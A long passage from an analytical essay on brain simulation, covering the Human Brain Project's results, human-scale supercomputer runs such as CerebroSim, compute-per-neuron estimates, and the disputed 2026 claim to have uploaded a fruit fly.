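The critics got much of what they wanted. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a committee of independent specialists told the project to define its goals more clearly and to bring cognitive neuroscience back. In February 2015 the project's board of directors voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body. The following year the project launched six technical platforms in areas such as brain simulation, computing and robotics.

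### What the project had delivered by 2023

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. It had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Its final report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, lists 155 institutions and 3,137 publications.

The Human Brain Project's best-known product is an atlas of about 200 brain structures, which researchers used to identify six previously unknown regions in the front of the brain. The project also produced a detailed map of part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. A clinical trial recruited 356 people with epilepsy at 11 French hospitals to test whether a computer model fitted to a patient's brain scans can help surgeons find where seizures start. Scans cannot resolve single neurons, so these models treat whole patches of brain as units.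 The project's most practical use of simulation therefore needed much less biological detail than Blue Brain's model of a tiny piece of rat cortex.

Most defenders of the project regard the tools and data as its main product. The most important of these is EBRAINS, an online platform where scientists can use the atlas and run simulations. John Ngai, who directs the comparable BRAIN Initiative in the US, called it valuable and said that similar platforms lacked its scale and services. He also argued that gathering data without a hypothesis is defensible when the steps toward a large goal are uncertain. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says that an independent panel assessed the project very positively for the Commission, but EBRAINS is not a neutral source because it came out of the project.

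Frégnac, who had remained a member, was less impressed: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work.

These judgements differ mostly over what the money was for. The project did reasonably well as shared infrastructure, although in March 2023 the Commission turned down a €38 million application to keep EBRAINS running, before inviting the team to reapply. It failed to simulate a human brain, and for most of its duration simulating one wasn't really its aim. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that it would have won the funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal." If he is right, the ten-year promise helped the project win its grant, even though it failed as a forecast.

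### A whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, presented a simulation that combined much of Blue Brain's detail with a scale closer to IBM's. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with more than 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments. The team took the cells' properties and the connections between regions from the Allen Institute's databases.

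The full-scale run used 145,728 of the 158,976 nodes (separate computers) in Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side, told GeekWire that each simulated second took no more than 32 seconds to compute, and that even much smaller models of this kind often run thousands of times slower than real time.

The program performed an estimated 7.31 PFLOP/s (7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s). On the standard ranking test, that many Fugaku nodes would manage about 405 PFLOP/s, so the simulation ran at under 2% of the test speed. At a slowdown of 32, the arithmetic comes to:

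FLOP per simulated second = 7.31 × 10^15 × 32 = 2.3 × 10^17

That is about 26 billion FLOP per neuron. IBM's 2009 method, which multiplied the machine's rated speed by the slowdown, would have given a figure 55 times higher.

The simulation has less biological detail than its neuron count suggests. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the public documentation for the simulation program, explains that the model neurons have their main ion channels only around the cell body and use a simplified stand-in for the axon. Their dendrites have realistic shapes but probably cannot produce local spikes, which are one of the main reasons for modelling dendrites. The program chooses the exact position of each synapse at random, within rules about which populations connect. It accepts only a constant current as input, so a user can activate the simulated cortex but cannot give it sensory input.

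The lack of sensory input also rules out the most obvious test of the model, which is whether its visual areas respond to a picture as a mouse's do. When the team announced the work, it reported the model's size and speed but no comparison between the simulated activity and recordings from a mouse.

Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, detailed sensory input, and the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons, and that fixing any of these properly would take much more data than anyone has. He also said that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but warned that getting a model to run does not make it "complete or accurate." Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, called the work "only the first step," and neither of them gave a date for simulating a human brain.

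### Why ten years was not enough

Computing power was part of the problem. Markram told Scientific American in 2015 that the rat model ran a billion calculations every 25 microseconds, presumably meaning each step of simulated time. Scaled up by the number of neurons, that gives:

rat model = 10^9 ÷ 0.000025 = 4 × 10^13 calculations per simulated second

human brain = 4 × 10^13 × (86 billion ÷ 31,000) = 1.1 × 10^20

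Markram said that simulating a human brain would take a billion times the computing power of the rat model, or 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. This is 360 times more than the neuron count implies, and he did not explain the difference. Even the lower figure is about a hundred times the speed of the first exaFLOP/s supercomputer, which arrived in 2022, so nobody could have run such a model in real time by 2019. But researchers can work with a simulation that runs a few hundred or a few thousand times slower than real time, and a slow simulation of a human brain would still have been a major achievement. If computing had been the only obstacle, the project should at least have had a finished model ready to run on a fast enough machine.

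It had nothing of the kind, because the data were missing. The rat model is the best evidence for this. Computing was no longer the obstacle at 31,000 neurons, and the team had spent years studying some of the best-known tissue in neuroscience, but they still lacked measured strengths for most types of connection. Human tissue is much harder to obtain, and most of the brain has been studied less than this patch of rat cortex. Blue Brain also based its wiring on a rule of chance contact. Seung adds that neuroscientists had already found connections that break this rule, and he expected them to find many more.

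The lack of a theory made the shortage of data worse. Someone who knew what a patch of cortex computes could work out which measurements matter and ignore the rest. Without that knowledge, Markram's team had to treat every ion channel and synapse type as possibly essential, and they had no way to tell when the model was good enough, a problem that more data alone would not have solved.

The missed date doesn't prove that Markram's method fails, because his plan never had a fair trial. He lost the leadership of the Human Brain Project less than two years after it began, the project received about 60% of the promised money, and the new management pursued other aims. These setbacks don't make his forecast credible, though. In 2015, after a decade of work under Markram's own direction, Blue Brain had modelled about one neuron for every 2.8 million in a human brain, in a different species, with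 guesses for most of the synapses.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute said brain emulation still needs better recordings of activity, better wiring maps and better models built from both. It warned that even with vastly more computing power, scientists might still have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and chemistry. It put the emulation of a human brain a few decades away, which is closer to what Markram said in 2006 than to what he said in 2009.

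## Human-brain-scale simulations on supercomputers since 2024

Since 2024, three teams have worked on simulations at the scale of a human brain or cortex. They avoided Blue Brain's shortage of data mainly by using point neurons, which have few parameters to measure, and by setting the connections between neurons from brain scans or at random. Two Chinese teams ran networks of 86 billion neurons. The third team, at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, has so far published a much smaller run and a projection, although some news coverage gave a different impression.

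### The Digital Brain

The model that ran 120 times slower than real time is Fudan University's Digital Brain. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) first described it in a preprint, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, and the journal version followed in December 2024. The full network has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 GPUs, the graphics chips that AI developers also use for training, so each chip handled about 6 million neurons.

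"Assimilation" means adjusting a model until its output fits measurements. The Fudan team used measurements from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity. The team has reported that larger models and models with more lifelike architecture match the scans more closely, both at rest and during tasks. When the researchers removed the connections from the primary visual cortex to later visual areas, the match became significantly worse in the hippocampus but changed only slightly over the brain as a whole.

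This is a better test than IBM's in 2009, because the team changed the wiring and looked for an effect. But the overall score hardly changed, even though a person who lost those connections would lose most of their sight, so the score is not very sensitive to wiring. fMRI also averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons or more at each point, so a good fit to fMRI data is weak evidence that the individual neurons are simulated correctly.

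### What Jülich has run

Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reported that a Jülich team had shown it could run a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on Jülich's JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer. The team's paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), projects a network of that size for JUPITER but does not describe running one. The team took its measurements mainly on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, and the largest network it ran had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. The projected network has 87 times as many neurons and 39 times as many synapses.

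Leonardo's operators restrict larger runs, so the team used dry runs to estimate roughly how much memory each GPU would need and how long construction would take. In a dry run, four processes on a single computer each built their share of a much bigger network, as if thousands of other processes were building the rest. No spikes travel through this network, so a dry run can't measure how fast it would run. Where the team could compare dry runs with real ones, the real runs used more memory than predicted at the settings that kept the most data on the GPU.

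The test network consists of one excitatory and one inhibitory population, with no anatomical structure, and any neuron can connect to any other at random. It has 11,250 synapses per neuron, about 20 times as many as the Digital Brain. The Digital Brain therefore has 373 times as many neurons as the Leonardo network but only 18 times as many synapses. Golosio and colleagues also point out that their program stores information about individual synapses, while the Digital Brain does not. This information matters for any later work on learning, which changes synapses individually.

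Even the network planned for JUPITER, with 100 trillion connections, might have fewer than a human cortex. Golosio and colleagues estimate that 35 trillion connections, the most that all of Leonardo could hold, is about 10% of the human cortex's total, which implies a total of about 350 trillion.

Jülich does not appear to have published a full run since then. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026), a paper on the same family of simulation software, mentions access to JEDI, JUPITER's smaller development system, in its acknowledgements. According to NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, JUPITER did run CytoNet, an AI model that analyses images of brain tissue but does not simulate neural activity. Its developers trained it on 6.5 petabytes of data from 21 post-mortem brains.

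### Would a larger network behave differently?

Tangermann writes that the JUPITER team wants to combine several models of smaller brain regions, which would be more ambitious than simulating a random network. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes some of the candidates. One represents each area of a human cortical hemisphere by a small patch, with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses in all. Its developers reported that it agreed with recordings of single neurons and with fMRI measurements of how the activity of different areas rises and falls together.

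Markus Diesmann, who leads the work, argues that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones." Results from another Jülich model partly support this. When researchers there extended a simulated patch of cortex from under one square millimetre to sixteen, waves of activity travelled across it, as they do in real cortex but had not done in the smaller model. Size changed the pattern of activity, but the researchers gave neither network a task, so the result doesn't show that the larger one could do more.

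Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, was less hopeful. He said that researchers may manage simulations of a brain's size, but "we can't make simulations of the brain." He does not oppose large simulations, and he helped to develop an early method for generating synapses as a program runs. One of the Jülich paper's authors also works at Sussex. The Leonardo network illustrates his point, because more GPUs would bring it to 20 billion neurons without making its wiring any more like a brain's.

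### Where CerebroSim's parts come from

Among simulations claimed to reflect human anatomy, the largest so far by number of synapses ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China. In June 2026, TOP500 ranked LineShine the world's fastest supercomputer on the standard ranking test (*LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that used 18,432 of the machine's 22,680 nodes. Yutong Lu, the paper's corresponding author, is LineShine's chief designer, so the simulation also served to demonstrate the computer.

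The team used an MRI scan to estimate the number of neurons in each part of the brain. It divided the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and estimated the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies, in each one. It assumed that the number of neurons in a voxel is proportional to that volume. The team assigned 16 billion neurons to 18,432 voxels in the cortex and 70 billion to 1,536 voxels in the rest of the brain, an average of about 870,000 neurons per voxel in the cortex and 46 million elsewhere. The number of cortical voxels equals the number of nodes, which suggests that the team chose its map of the cortex partly to suit the machine.

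The long-distance wiring comes from diffusion imaging, a type of MRI that detects how water moves along bundles of nerve fibres. The scan gives a connection strength for each pair of voxels. Feng and colleagues divide each strength by the total for the sending voxel and treat the result as a probability. A voxel with links of strength 6, 3 and 1 to three others would send them 60%, 30% and 10% of its connections, on average. The scan doesn't show which neurons connect, or even which way signals travel along a bundle.

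Inside each voxel, the team placed a small standard circuit of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and added random background input. The team drew each synapse's weight and delay from a normal distribution. The weights stay fixed, so the network cannot learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they considered the biological evidence too limited to set its parameters across a whole brain.

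Because the synapses are random and fixed, CerebroSim can also save a lot of memory by regenerating them instead of storing them. At the 16 bytes per synapse that IBM allowed in its cat-scale simulation, 100 trillion synapses would take up 1.6 petabytes, more than the 1.2 petabytes of fast memory on the nodes in the run. When a neuron spikes, CerebroSim feeds the neuron's number and some other values into a random number generator, which returns the neuron's targets, weights and delays. The generator returns the same synapses for that neuron each time, so the program can discard them after use. In a test on under 1% of the model's brain regions, regeneration and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original.

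The method works only because the synapses are random and never change. If the network could learn, the program would have to store every synapse that learning had altered. A person's synapses depend on experience, so a short formula is unlikely to reproduce them.

### The plots of 5,638 neurons

The biological evidence in the CerebroSim paper consists mainly of two plots of spikes, one for a normal brain and one for a brain with epilepsy. Each plot shows 5,638 neurons, about one in every 15 million in the simulation, from four voxels in the part of the cortex that processes touch.

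In the normal plot, the neurons fire steadily. In the epilepsy plot, the excitatory neurons fire in irregular clusters and the inhibitory neurons follow them less closely. Feng and colleagues describe these differences but do not quantify them or compare either plot with recordings from people. Their text also does not explain how the settings of the two networks differ. Steady firing is weak evidence anyway, like the rhythms in IBM's cat-scale network.

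The Fudan team at least fitted its model to fMRI. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals, which they call a promising direction for research rather than a barrier. They may be right that it is promising, but for now the scans support only the rough layout of their model, and the paper does not tie the model's activity to that of a real brain.

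### From 24.44 PFLOP/s to a cost per neuron

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 PFLOP/s, and the computation in the main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, or 48 minutes. The total is:

24.44 × 10^15 × 2,900 = 7.1 × 10^19 FLOP

Dividing this by the brain time the run covered would give FLOP per simulated second, but the paper's text gives neither that duration nor a slowdown factor. The omission is odd in a paper about performance, and it makes the 24.44 PFLOP/s figure much less useful as evidence about brains.

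The missing figure also affects comparisons with other simulations. Dividing each program's sustained speed by its number of neurons gives:

CerebroSim = 24.44 × 10^15 ÷ 86 billion = 2.8 × 10^5 FLOP/s per neuron

mouse cortex on Fugaku = 7.31 × 10^15 ÷ 9 million = 8.1 × 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron

By this measure, a mouse neuron on Fugaku, with its hundreds of compartments, takes about 2,900 times as much computing as one of CerebroSim's point neurons. But these are operations per second of computer time. Corrected for Fugaku's slowdown factor of 32, the mouse figure is 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per neuron for each second of brain time. CerebroSim's figure needs the same correction, and the result depends on the unknown duration:

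| Brain time covered by the run | Slowdown factor | FLOP per simulated second | The same, per neuron | Cost of a mouse neuron compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2,900 | 7.1 × 10^19 | 8.2 × 10^8 | 32 times |
| 10 seconds | 290 | 7.1 × 10^18 | 8.2 × 10^7 | 320 times |
| 60 seconds | 48 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^7 | 1,900 times |

Most of the apparent gap between the two kinds of neuron comes from the difference in slowdown if the run covered only one second, but most of it is real if the run covered a minute.

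A rough check suggests that CerebroSim performs much more arithmetic than its basic equations require. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs at most 40 FLOP per millisecond, or 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP per simulated second for 86 billion neurons. Even if the synapses add ten times that amount, 7.1 × 10^19 FLOP would be enough for about half an hour of brain time. The run would then have been close to real time, and a team that had simulated a human-sized network at that speed would surely have mentioned it. The run probably simulated a much shorter period, with many more operations per simulated second than the equations require.

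Based on the mouse figure, a more detailed human-scale simulation, with 86 billion neurons like those modeled on Fugaku, would take roughly 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP per simulated second. At CerebroSim's sustained speed, LineShine would need about 25 hours to compute that second, if the model fitted in its memory.

### Why the processors mostly wait

The 18,432 nodes that ran CerebroSim have a theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the simulation used 1.1% of that. When a model neuron spikes, the program looks up the target, weight and delay of each of its synapses, then adds a number to each target's input. The addition takes almost no time, but fetching the data takes much longer because the targets are scattered through memory and the processor does little else with each item.

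LineShine's results on two standard tests show how much this matters. HPL, the test behind the main supercomputer ranking, solves a dense set of equations, in which a processor can reuse each number many times after fetching it. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives an HPL result of 2,198 PFLOP/s. The second test, HPCG, uses sparse equations, which require much more fetching and allow much less reuse. LineShine reached 22 PFLOP/s on HPCG, close to what CerebroSim achieved. The low percentage is therefore probably normal for this kind of work on this machine, and not a sign of careless programming.

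The speed gap between two computers also depends on the test. Dongarra lists Fugaku at 415 PFLOP/s on HPL and 13 PFLOP/s on HPCG. LineShine is about five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 1.7 times as fast on HPCG. The HPCG comparison is probably the better guide for brain simulation.

Memory size is a separate limit from memory speed. Golosio and colleagues also simulated 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.13 million neurons. On one machine, each GPU had room for only one area, so the team needed 32 GPUs. On Leonardo, whose GPUs have more memory, the team could fit the whole model on eight, although the amount of arithmetic was the same.

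The nodes also have to exchange spikes. CerebroSim ran as almost 295,000 processes, and each had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The average message was 357 bytes, while network links typically come close to full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Messages of that size would use about 4% of a link's capacity if sent one by one.

Feng and colleagues solved much of this by sending messages through intermediate nodes, which bundle messages going the same way. They also used the model's axon delays, which let the program send a spike early and keep computing until the spike is due. These changes made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than standard communication methods did, without changing the model.

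Adding nodes stops speeding up a simulation once communication takes longer than the computation it overlaps with. When the team simulated half the brain, increasing the nodes eightfold, from 2,304 to 18,432, made the simulation only about 5.7 times faster. Better software can sometimes help more than new hardware. Research & Development World reported that better data structures cut the run time of an earlier Jülich simulation of 0.52 billion neurons from 28.5 to 5.2 minutes per simulated second.

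### What forecasts based only on FLOP/s miss

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips now limit mammal-scale simulations more than processing power does. Forecasts of real-time human-scale simulation that extrapolate from FLOP/s will therefore tend to be too early. On the hardware trends Zanichelli and colleagues report, peak processor speed would grow about 240-fold in ten years, while memory bandwidth would grow only about tenfold. A simulation that spends most of its time waiting for memory would benefit little from growth in processor speed beyond tenfold.

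Estimates of how much computing a brain does can also be too high. IBM's 2009 method relied on the machine's speed on the ranking test. If applied to CerebroSim, it would count about 73 times as many operations as the program performed. This error is separate from the question of whether the model neurons are detailed enough, and it would make human-level AI look further away than the same simulation implies.

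Limits on memory and communication matter less for today's AI. Training a large language model consists mostly of multiplying dense matrices, which is much more like HPL than HPCG, so the chips spend a far larger share of their time on arithmetic. For this kind of AI, FLOP is a reasonable measure of what developers can afford, provided that the brain estimate counts operations and not the rated speed of a mostly idle machine. If human-level AI turned out to need sparse, irregular spikes like the brain's, forecasters would also have to project memory and network speeds.

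## The claimed upload of a fruit fly in 2026

Nobody has a connectome of a human brain, so the human-scale simulations had to fill in their wiring from scans and random numbers, but fruit fly modellers can use a real map. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts that in October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed a connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, announced that it had used this map to upload a fly. The best-supported part of that claim is the Berkeley brain model of 2024, whose first author, Philip Shiu, is now Eon's head of engineering.

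### What the 2024 model predicted

The model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* gives every synapse the same strength and treats it as excitatory or inhibitory based on the chemical its neuron probably releases. Shiu's team activated sensory neurons in the model and checked which other neurons fired. Sugar makes a hungry fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the model's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run. After the team shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in one run out of 100. The comparison slightly favours the unshuffled model, though, because the team had used MN9's response to sugar to set the synaptic strength.

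The predictions about other neurons are better evidence. The team genetically modified 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region so that light would activate them, then tested each type in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not, 4 did.

Biologists had suspected that one class of taste neuron, Ir94e, attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons instead suppressed feeding, except when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on flies then confirmed both results.

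The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by shutting off another inhibitory neuron. It could not reproduce this effect because its neurons are silent until something drives them, and inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that probably works through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test agreed with experiments. Without the light-activation screen, the figure was 84%. If each cell type in the screen counts as one prediction, the total breaks down as follows:

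screen = 10 + 91 = 101 correct out of 106 (95%)

all other tests = about 49 correct out of 58 (84%)

total = 150 correct out of 164 (91%)

It was easy to score well on the screen because only 14 of the 106 types made the fly extend its proboscis. Always predicting "no" would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. The model's achievement was to pick out 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm.

The 91% is therefore a score for predictions about particular neurons, most of them in circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. It doesn't measure how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one, because in 2024 the model had no body.

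### How Eon joined the brain to a body

In early March 2026, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a fly walking toward slices of banana, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating. On 8 March, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), the chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and said it had "91% behavior accuracy." He attributed the result to the map of connections, the synapse counts, the division into excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the leaky integrate-and-fire equation.

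The 91% almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper, where it describes something else. Wissner-Gross's announcement, preserved in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave the brain model's accuracy as 95%, which probably reflects the screen alone.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the method. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published physics model with 87 joints. The simulation runs in a repeating cycle. When a virtual leg touches sugar, or virtual dust lands on an antenna, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few output neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. oDN1 sets forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 set direction, MN9 triggers feeding, and other cells trigger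 grooming. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes the sensory input for the next cycle.

In Eon's simulation, the descending neurons send commands such as "faster" or "left" to controllers that developers had already trained to imitate walking flies. These controllers work out what each joint should do. In a real fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this. The simulation has none of those neurons, so the controllers produce the walking, but Andregg's list of four ingredients does not include the controllers.

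Eon Systems conceded in this post that it had chosen some of the links between neurons and movements by hand, and that it used only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. It called the simulated visual system "somewhat decorative" because the system barely affected behaviour. Most importantly, the company said that nobody should yet read the results as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

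### The objections and Eon's replies

Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately advised Eon. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes his complaint that he had told the company not to claim an upload "unless you had damn good evidence." In a longer public statement, he called the video misleading. He wrote that neuroscientists most lack a record of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and chemically, and that he expected a true fly upload to take years or decades. Hayworth has long argued for preserving brains for future uploading, so he had no reason to belittle the goal.

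Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain. According to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), he said the simulation had the connections but not the neurotransmitters or connection strengths. His criticism is a little unfair to Shiu's model, which uses predicted neurotransmitters and estimates connection strengths from synapse counts. But nobody has measured those strengths across the brain, and Nayebi was right that the motor system isn't an upload either.

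The most thorough critique came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body model that can already walk can hide the brain model's mistakes by turning a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step. Viewers then credit the brain model with the body model's skill. The foundation wants the simulated neurons' firing patterns compared with those of a living fly, but Eon published no such comparison.

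*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* goes further and argues that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the connectome: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. That is probably true, and NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown a similar fly navigating without any connectome. Still, the brain model in Eon's version affects the fly's behavior. If the connection strengths were shuffled, the fly would still walk, but judging by the 2024 test, sugar would rarely make it eat.

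Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge put these criticisms to him. He agreed that the fly "isn't a perfect replica" but said he did not think of uploading as "a binary concept." If uploading is a matter of degree, however, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so is any other model that uses anatomical data. Andregg also said his group and its collaborators believed the fly was conscious in a limited sense, but he offered no evidence. Shiu was more modest. He told The Transmitter, for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly," and he preferred the terms "digital twin" or "embodied model."

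Six months earlier, Shiu had co-authored the brain emulation report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which described the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as unresolved. Andregg presented the fly as evidence on that question. He wrote that it showed how much information the wiring captures, as opposed to the neuron model, and that this was great news for full emulation.

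### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington released an experiment that bears directly on Andregg's inference. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk. They had begun the work in December 2025 and hurried to finish it after seeing Eon's video. The simulation works like this:

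1. Sensors in the fly's body report 148 values, such as the angle of each leg joint and how fast it is changing.
2. The program mixes these values at random and feeds them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, whether those neurons normally detect touch, chemicals or anything else.
3. The signals spread through a model of all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*. As in Shiu's model, the strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses, and its sign on the sending neuron's transmitter.
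4. An artificial neural network, the decoder, reads the worm's motor neurons. It condenses their activity into 16 numbers and turns these into commands for the 42 actuators that drive the fly's legs.
5. The legs move, the sensor values change, and the cycle repeats.

At first the decoder's commands were useless. The team trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to make the better-scoring ones more likely. The score depended on how closely the leg movements matched recordings of real walking flies. The training changed only the decoder, not the worm's connections.

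The sphinx walked with joint angles and leg coordination like a fly's. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six legs, so the decoder must have learned them. Brunton and colleagues call their own model "scientifically meaningless" and conclude that a model can match an animal's behaviour without matching its biology.

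The result means that realistic walking after this kind of training is not evidence that the simulated body is connected to the right brain. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked as well. Any network with varied enough activity gives the decoder a rich mixture of the body's recent signals, from which it can learn to extract those needed for walking.

But the sphinx doesn't reproduce Eon's set-up. The Transmitter reported that Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning to connect its parts, but Eon's post describes links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. A trained component produces the walking in both cases, but Eon's fly uses a general walking controller that takes simple commands, while the sphinx's decoder had to be trained to read one particular worm network.

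### The eLife reviews

The journal eLife published the sphinx paper with three anonymous reviews on 17 August 2026, before any revision. The editors called the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid," but wanted more analysis.

In a public review of *The digital sphinx*, the first reviewer agreed that Eon's claims deserved a challenge but thought the paper also lacked rigour. Brunton and colleagues had asserted that a random network would do as well as the worm's connectome, but had not tried one. The reviewer asked them to replace the connectome with a random network, a shuffled version of it, or some other simple system. The reviewer also pointed out that Eon had released no paper or code, which left Brunton's team arguing against an undefined target.

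These missing controls matter less for the main conclusion than for the explanation. One wrong brain that makes the body walk is enough to show that walking doesn't prove a brain is correct. To show that the worm's wiring contributed nothing, the team would need to test the shuffled version. It could also have removed the worm's wiring and fed the body's signals straight into the decoder.

The other two reviewers objected that the decoder might have used a real rhythm from the worm, since worms crawl by rhythmic bending and flies walk with the help of rhythmic circuits in the nerve cord. In that case the model would not be entirely meaningless, and the trick might fail for behaviour that isn't rhythmic. Brunton and colleagues attribute the cycles in the worm's activity to sensory signals from the stepping legs, which is plausible, but they would again need a shuffled network to confirm it.

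The third reviewer also asked how the team could have recognised that the model was meaningless if they hadn't deliberately made it so. If it had used a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections, the same walking would have looked like a success.

### Real and shuffled wiring compared

Two later fly simulations included such controls. Both used newer connectomes that cover the nerve cord as well as the brain, so they could include the motor neurons that Eon's fly lacked.

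In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) kept Shiu's settings and did not train the layers between network and body. With the real wiring, their fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. When they rewired the network but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, the fly reached 18%.

Two hand-written rules joined the network to the body, so this is weaker evidence for the wiring than it looks. One rule computes the turn by comparing the odour on the fly's left and right. The network supplies a single number, the valence, which sets how strongly the fly turns toward or away from the odour. In a smaller arena with three odour sources, the team removed the mushroom body, the brain region that produces this number, and the fly found none of the sources. When they fixed the valence at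 a constant value, the same damaged fly found all three. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the connectome computes the turn. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt their simulation and traced the navigation to the same rule.

The successful fly's brain activity was also wrong. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's main cells, but in the simulation it activated 68%, and most of them kept firing when there was no odour. The fly still reached nearly every source despite this unrealistic activity, which is the failure that the Carboncopies Foundation had warned about.

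Muñoz Arias also tested how much the wiring could do without trained controllers. In simulations using two connectomes, one female and one male, sugar made the fly extend its proboscis, and its legs resisted a push. But the legs could not hold the body up, and with all six on the ground the fly tipped over instead of walking. Muñoz Arias had to add an engineered controller for coordinated walking, as Eon had done.

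The failure to walk doesn't prove that point neurons are too simple, because the simulations also lack accurate synaptic strengths, direct electrical links between cells and the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons. Although the spiking leg circuits produced a rhythm in at most 5% of 4,320 runs, similar circuits oscillated when Muñoz Arias used an even simpler model, which computes each neuron's average firing rate instead of individual spikes.

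The model's synaptic strength was chosen to fit one connectome rather than measured in flies, and its settings don't carry over reliably to others. With the original FlyWire connectome, sugar neurons firing 200 times a second drive MN9 at more than 90 spikes a second. Minnick and colleagues used the same equation and synaptic strength with the newer female connectome, and MN9 fired at 1.9 spikes a second. Muñoz Arias used a different release of that connectome's synapse data and got a response about half the size of the original. Differences in how software detects synapses may explain part of this variation.

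### Using a walking fly in a brain estimate

Suppose a forecaster accepted Andregg's argument and treated Eon's fly as proof that leaky integrate-and-fire neurons are detailed enough. At 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give, and leaving out the synapses, the calculation would be:

fly brain = 127,400 × 40 × 1,000 = 5.1 × 10^9 FLOP/s

human brain = 5.1 × 10^9 × (86 billion ÷ 127,400) = 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

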